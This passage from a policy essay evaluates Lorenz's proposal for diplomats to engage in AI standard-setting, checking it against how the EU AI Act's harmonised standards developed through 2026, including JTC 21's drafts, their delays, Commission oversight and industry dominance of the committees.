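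The grants would go to civil society groups, which have little presence in SDOs because of the cost. Lorenz cited researcher Melanie Hart's estimate that having one engineer work on proposals and attend meetings around the world costs about $300,000 a year, which even some companies cannot afford. An advocacy group could use a grant to follow a standard from the first draft to the vote, since a single comment late in the process is easy to reject.

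Passive and active engagement overlap. Grants count as passive, although the people they would put into working groups might change the text. Lorenz conceded that a ministry collecting its own information from the working groups needs staff who can attend them for years. In practice, that is active engagement.

For ministries willing to go further, he recommended that they:

- approach the national committee first, since it is the way into the European and international bodies;
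- add a foreign policy perspective to the national standards strategy, so that it covers human rights as well as exports;
- work with other ministries to identify standards that endanger human rights, as they already do when they restrict exports of dual-use goods;
- coordinate with like-minded countries, but leave industry in charge of the process.

According to Lorenz, national committees already allowed officials to join their working groups but had trouble persuading them to come. Most who came were from economics ministries. Foreign ministries would have to hire industry specialists for posts normally reserved for diplomats, teach technology policy in their academies and give senior officials clear responsibility for it. These changes are close to the staffing reforms that Scott and colleagues had put off in 2018 because ministries seemed unlikely to accept them. Lorenz did not explain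 why ministries would accept them now, and he acknowledged that few European foreign ministries treated technology as a high priority.

He therefore advised them to start with standards on AI ethics and to take up cybersecurity and trade later. He did not pick specific standards or estimate a budget.

The US National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that advised Congress, proposed an interagency group on AI standards. The group would have five full-time employees from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency responsible for AI standards. The State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the development agency USAID and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would each send one person. Lorenz urged European foreign ministries to push for similar groups at home. He described this as following an American "example", although the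 commission had only recommended the group.

This is probably the most practical of his proposals for active engagement. Eleven people could follow far more standards than one diplomat, and the foreign ministry would need to supply only one of the eleven. That person would also have colleagues who understood the technical drafts.

### Shaping the rules or seeing them coming

Lorenz acknowledged that bringing in diplomats had limits. Companies dominate the SDOs, so technical standards have little political legitimacy. He did not think sending more officials would solve this unless a constitutional body such as a parliament had nominated them. A standards project can also take years and requires people who attend throughout. Companies and standards experts suspect governments of using SDOs for political ends, and he advised diplomats to "play by the rules of the game" rather than force their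 goals on the process.

He also warned that SDOs cannot fill gaps that politicians have left in the law. This is hard to reconcile with the importance he gave to Article 40. If the AI Act sets vague requirements and relies on standards for the details, SDOs will be filling such gaps.

The case is weakest on what diplomats would achieve by taking part. In his introduction, Lorenz wrote that ministries that stayed away would lose the chance to "help shape the global AI regulatory framework". Near the end, he wrote that engagement could help them "anticipate what is unequivocally coming", but could not stop companies from using standards to reach their main goals of interoperability, connectivity and market access.

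The two statements are compatible if diplomats leave those commercial goals alone and try to influence only the ethical content. Lorenz seems to have had something like this in mind, since he described the diplomat's task as persuading companies to make sure that their technical solutions meet the ethical requirements in a regulation. But the two are hard to separate, because companies have a commercial interest in the same provisions that a human rights official would want to change. More testing for bias makes a product more expensive, and a stricter rule on human oversight may keep some products off the market.

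The culture of the SDOs makes the task harder. Cihon found that anyone who wants to change a standard generally has to give technical reasons. Lorenz observed that participants know their work has geopolitical effects but do not discuss them openly. He believed diplomats' negotiating skill would be an asset, and it might help build a coalition before a vote. In the working group, though, a diplomat who objects that a draft threatens human rights must be able to identify the faulty test or missing requirement and propose a fix. An engineer or a specialist from a civil society group is more likely to be able to do that.

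Lorenz gave no example of a diplomat who had changed a technical standard. The clearest success in the literature of the time was Huawei's. According to Cihon, the company used a technical proposal to get its preferred coding method into part of the 5G mobile standard. China's government wanted more influence over standards, but Huawei's engineers had to supply the method. This evidence favors paying experts to take part over sending diplomats.

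Monitoring seems more likely to work because it does not depend on winning a technical argument. A ministry that learns early that a draft sets a weak test for bias can alert its own government, other countries or the European Commission. The Commission was already a formal liaison to SC 42, so it could see the documents, attend meetings, nominate experts and propose new work, though it had no vote.

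Lorenz also mentioned that states could shape standards more directly by cooperating on the laws within which the SDOs work. The more precisely a law defines its requirements, the less the engineers have to decide. Governments negotiated such laws in Brussels and in the political forums, where diplomats already had a seat and did not need to understand neural networks better than their counterparts.

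## What European AI standards since 2021 show about the argument

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three years after Lorenz's brief, and kept harmonized standards as the easiest way for companies to comply. Much of his argument can now be checked against events, although the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody has seen how the standards work in practice.

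### How much of the law is in the standards

Lorenz expected standards to supply much of the law's practical content. Risk management is a good test of that expectation because the Act is vague about the hardest part of it. Article 9 requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but the Act does not specify what level of risk to somebody's health or rights is acceptable.

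In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, the first of which was risk management. It issued an amended request in 2025, once the Act was law. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, wrote a draft of about 70 pages, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out for comment in May 2026. A provider that follows it would:

1. set criteria for acceptable risk, given the system's purpose and the ways people might misuse it;
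2. identify hazards and estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be;
3. compare these risks with the criteria;
4. test the system and reduce the risks;
5. judge the risk that remains, including the overall risk;
6. collect information after the system is on sale and act on it.

Article 9 outlines a similar process. The draft standard adds definitions, test plans, record keeping and rules on staff competence, so Lorenz was right that engineers would find most of their instructions in the standard.

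He also thought that technical committees would make political choices, but JTC 21 has mostly declined to make them. The draft tells providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its advice on interference with fundamental rights is in an annex that imposes no requirements. A company selling software that screens job applicants would therefore decide for itself how much risk of discrimination to accept, although an authority could challenge its decision.

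People involved in the work saw this problem early. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory for its *Bias baked in* (2025) that standards tend to describe a process, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the same group, which investigates corporate lobbying, that a company could complete every required step and still sell a harmful system.

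The draft may change. The European Commission will use a checklist to assess whether the finished standard has reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of their main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements, the Commission told the European Ombudsman a year later.

### Late standards and a later law

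The EU's method relies on the standards being ready when the law applies. Lorenz was right to think they could be years away. The Commission wanted them in 2025. Most high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later.

An early dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use it for the Act's quality management requirement. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year.

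Other drafts were also late. According to their catalogue entries, CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging, transparency and human oversight (*prEN 18229-1*) went out for comment more than 15 months after its due date, and its cybersecurity draft (*prEN 18282*) was about eight months late.

| Subject | Progress in 2026 | Forecast publication |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Adopted 12 July | Published |
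| Risk management | Out for comment in May | None given in the draft |
| Cybersecurity | Out for comment on 7 May | 12 January 2027 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Out for comment on 28 May | 30 May 2027 |

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts before the normal working groups saw them, and a draft that won enough support at the public comment stage, known as the enquiry, could skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "an exceptional and temporary measure". The quality management standard was due to enter its enquiry within weeks, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) records. According to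 the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials must still review each standard before it can have legal effect.

The EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems despite these shortcuts. When the European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, it gave the lack of harmonized standards as one reason. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also cites delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks. The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* by Danish Standards, which runs the JTC 21 secretariat.

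The new timetable is still tight. If the standard on logging and human oversight appears at the end of May 2027, the Commission will have about six months to review it, and companies will have even less time to adapt. The postponement also supports Lorenz's view that the standards matter, because lawmakers delayed the requirements rather than apply them without the standards.

### The Commission's influence

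Lorenz believed that governments could gain influence over standards if they paid attention to them. Hennessy and Mügge provide the best evidence on this in *European standardization in flux* (2026). They studied more than fifty documents, interviewed ten people off the record, and concluded that the EU has far more ways to influence standard-setting than its reputation for weakness suggests.

The Commission has some legal powers over European AI standards. It writes the request for them and decides whether to cite the result. Since a 2022 amendment to EU law, only national standards bodies may make decisions on standards the Commission requests. The Commission had complained that multinationals held too many votes, especially in ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. It then gave ETSI a secondary role in the AI request. It also helps fund all three European standards bodies.

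The European Commission became more closely involved in AI standards than it usually does in standards work. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but the Commission says they do not write the standards. It is also using its own staff to assess the finished texts, a job that outside consultants normally do.

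The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows what this involvement can achieve. The international standard defines risk in terms of risks to an organization, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who worked on both sets of standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. JTC 21's risk management draft now excludes risks to organizations.

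This is close to what Lorenz had hoped diplomats would do, since public officials used a human rights argument to keep an unsuitable industry text out of European law. But the Commission didn't do it alone, because experts in JTC 21 also questioned the definition, according to Hennessy and Mügge. A Commission policymaker told them that people win arguments in standard-setting by knowing the substance, and that political pressure does not work.

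Article 41 also lets the Commission issue common specifications, technical rules of its own that can replace harmonized standards when these are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it said that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This power gives the Commission some leverage over JTC 21 even if it never writes a specification.

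In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, warned that extending such specifications to more laws before the planned reform of European standardization could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. Hennessy and Mügge wrote that if Commission pressure was behind the shortcuts of October 2025, the Commission had gone well beyond its remit. The Commission has since said that it "urged CEN and CENELEC to take action" on the delays, but not that it asked for these particular measures. National bodies in Europe and the United States objected to the measures.

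The Commission has much less control over ISO and IEC, whose daily work it cannot supervise. Lorenz was right that public authorities could gain influence, at least in Europe, but most of that influence comes from legal powers that a single foreign ministry lacks.

### Companies, civil society and money

Lorenz had warned that companies dominated SDOs and that civil society groups would need grants to take part. JTC 21 doesn't publish its members' affiliations, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they were members or whom others described as members.

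| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the sample. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

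The count is incomplete. The Commission told the investigators that more than 200 experts were involved, and Hennessy and Mügge cite a later figure of over 1,000. Consultants use LinkedIn to find clients, so they have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work. This is an obvious reason to expect a bias in what people reported about themselves, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect one.

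The standards bodies did not give the investigators a list of participants. JTC 21 later began its own questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It did not give the number of responses or define "independents". Some of the difference from Corporate Europe Observatory's count may come from consultants who called themselves independent but whom the group counted with business. A year before, the Commission had acknowledged that most participants came from industry, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

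Figures for the national committees are more reliable because some committees publish their members. Two of the 89 members in Britain came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 in the Netherlands came from industry. A multinational can join several of these committees and have a say in several countries' votes. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organization BEUC, described an expert from one country defending a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company.

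Lorenz was also right about money. The EU pays four organizations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests, but none of them can vote. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, including AI. At the cost Lorenz cited, this would pay for only one engineer. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million and has experts in every JTC 21 working group.

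This funding has brought some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for the risk management standard. But some ISO and IEC committees have rejected ETUC and Small Business Standards even as non-voting partners.

ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained that people outside the committees can comment during the enquiry, even if they do not belong to a national standards body. The October 2025 shortcuts have made commenting much less useful. If a draft passes the enquiry and skips the final vote, JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version, so the first version could be published unchanged even if an advocacy group had found a serious flaw in it.

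### Whether private bodies should decide on rights

A more basic objection, which a balanced committee would not resolve, is that private organizations should not settle questions of fundamental rights. European standards for products such as toys and medical devices deal with health and safety. The AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonized standards for fundamental rights as well. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC accepted that standards can usefully keep technical details out of legislation, but did not think private organizations should make decisions about rights. While the Act was being negotiated, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, urged lawmakers to ask how much political power they were handing over and to whom.

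The Commission answers that private bodies do not make the final decision. It checks each standard against the law before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterward. In its request, the Commission also told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights. ANEC made a related argument in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, calling for standards to follow political decisions, clearer requests from the Commission, and a permanent group of specialists from several fields to assess the results.

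Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful but suggested ways to make the process more transparent.

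The review is a safeguard when a standard contradicts the law, as ISO/IEC 42001 did, but it offers less protection when the law itself is vague. Article 9 uses the word "acceptable" but sets no limit against which an official could check the risk management standard. If the Commission approves the present draft, each company will decide what is acceptable. If it demands stricter limits, civil servants will in effect set them. Lorenz had warned that SDOs could not fill gaps left by politicians, and this is one of those gaps. Parliament and the member states could have narrowed it by writing limits for particular uses into the Act.

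### Foreign ministries

Finally, Lorenz claimed that foreign ministries could enter this field themselves. Australia's foreign ministry took a step in that direction in 2024 by funding a guide for negotiators. The guide can prepare diplomats for the work, but it does not show that they have influenced a standard.

In Europe, departments other than the diplomatic ones have done most of the work on AI standards. Hennessy and Mügge say the Commission's departments for industry and for digital policy were involved. They do not mention Germany's Foreign Office or the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. There is no sign that diplomats have played a significant part, though JTC 21's confidentiality rules mean that one could have joined without the public knowing.

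In 2022 the Commission complained that member states, standards bodies and companies were not coordinating or sharing resources in international standardization. The following year it set up a forum of 55 senior representatives under its industry department. The forum concluded that influence comes from delegates with technical expertise who can propose and draft standards, and it recommended more money for Europeans to take part in international work. Both points are closer to Lorenz's proposal for grants than to his hope of sending diplomats.

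Germany did influence the European work early on, but through its standards body. CEN and CENELEC based their decision to create JTC 21 partly on the German road map for AI standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The same road map had led Lorenz to rate Germany's international promotion as weak.

His claim that ministries could take part remains plausible. The Commission has repeatedly encouraged national authorities to join JTC 21, and the delays have given them more time to join. But the evidence so far suggests that ministries are better placed to take part if they already employ people who understand the technology, and few foreign ministries do.
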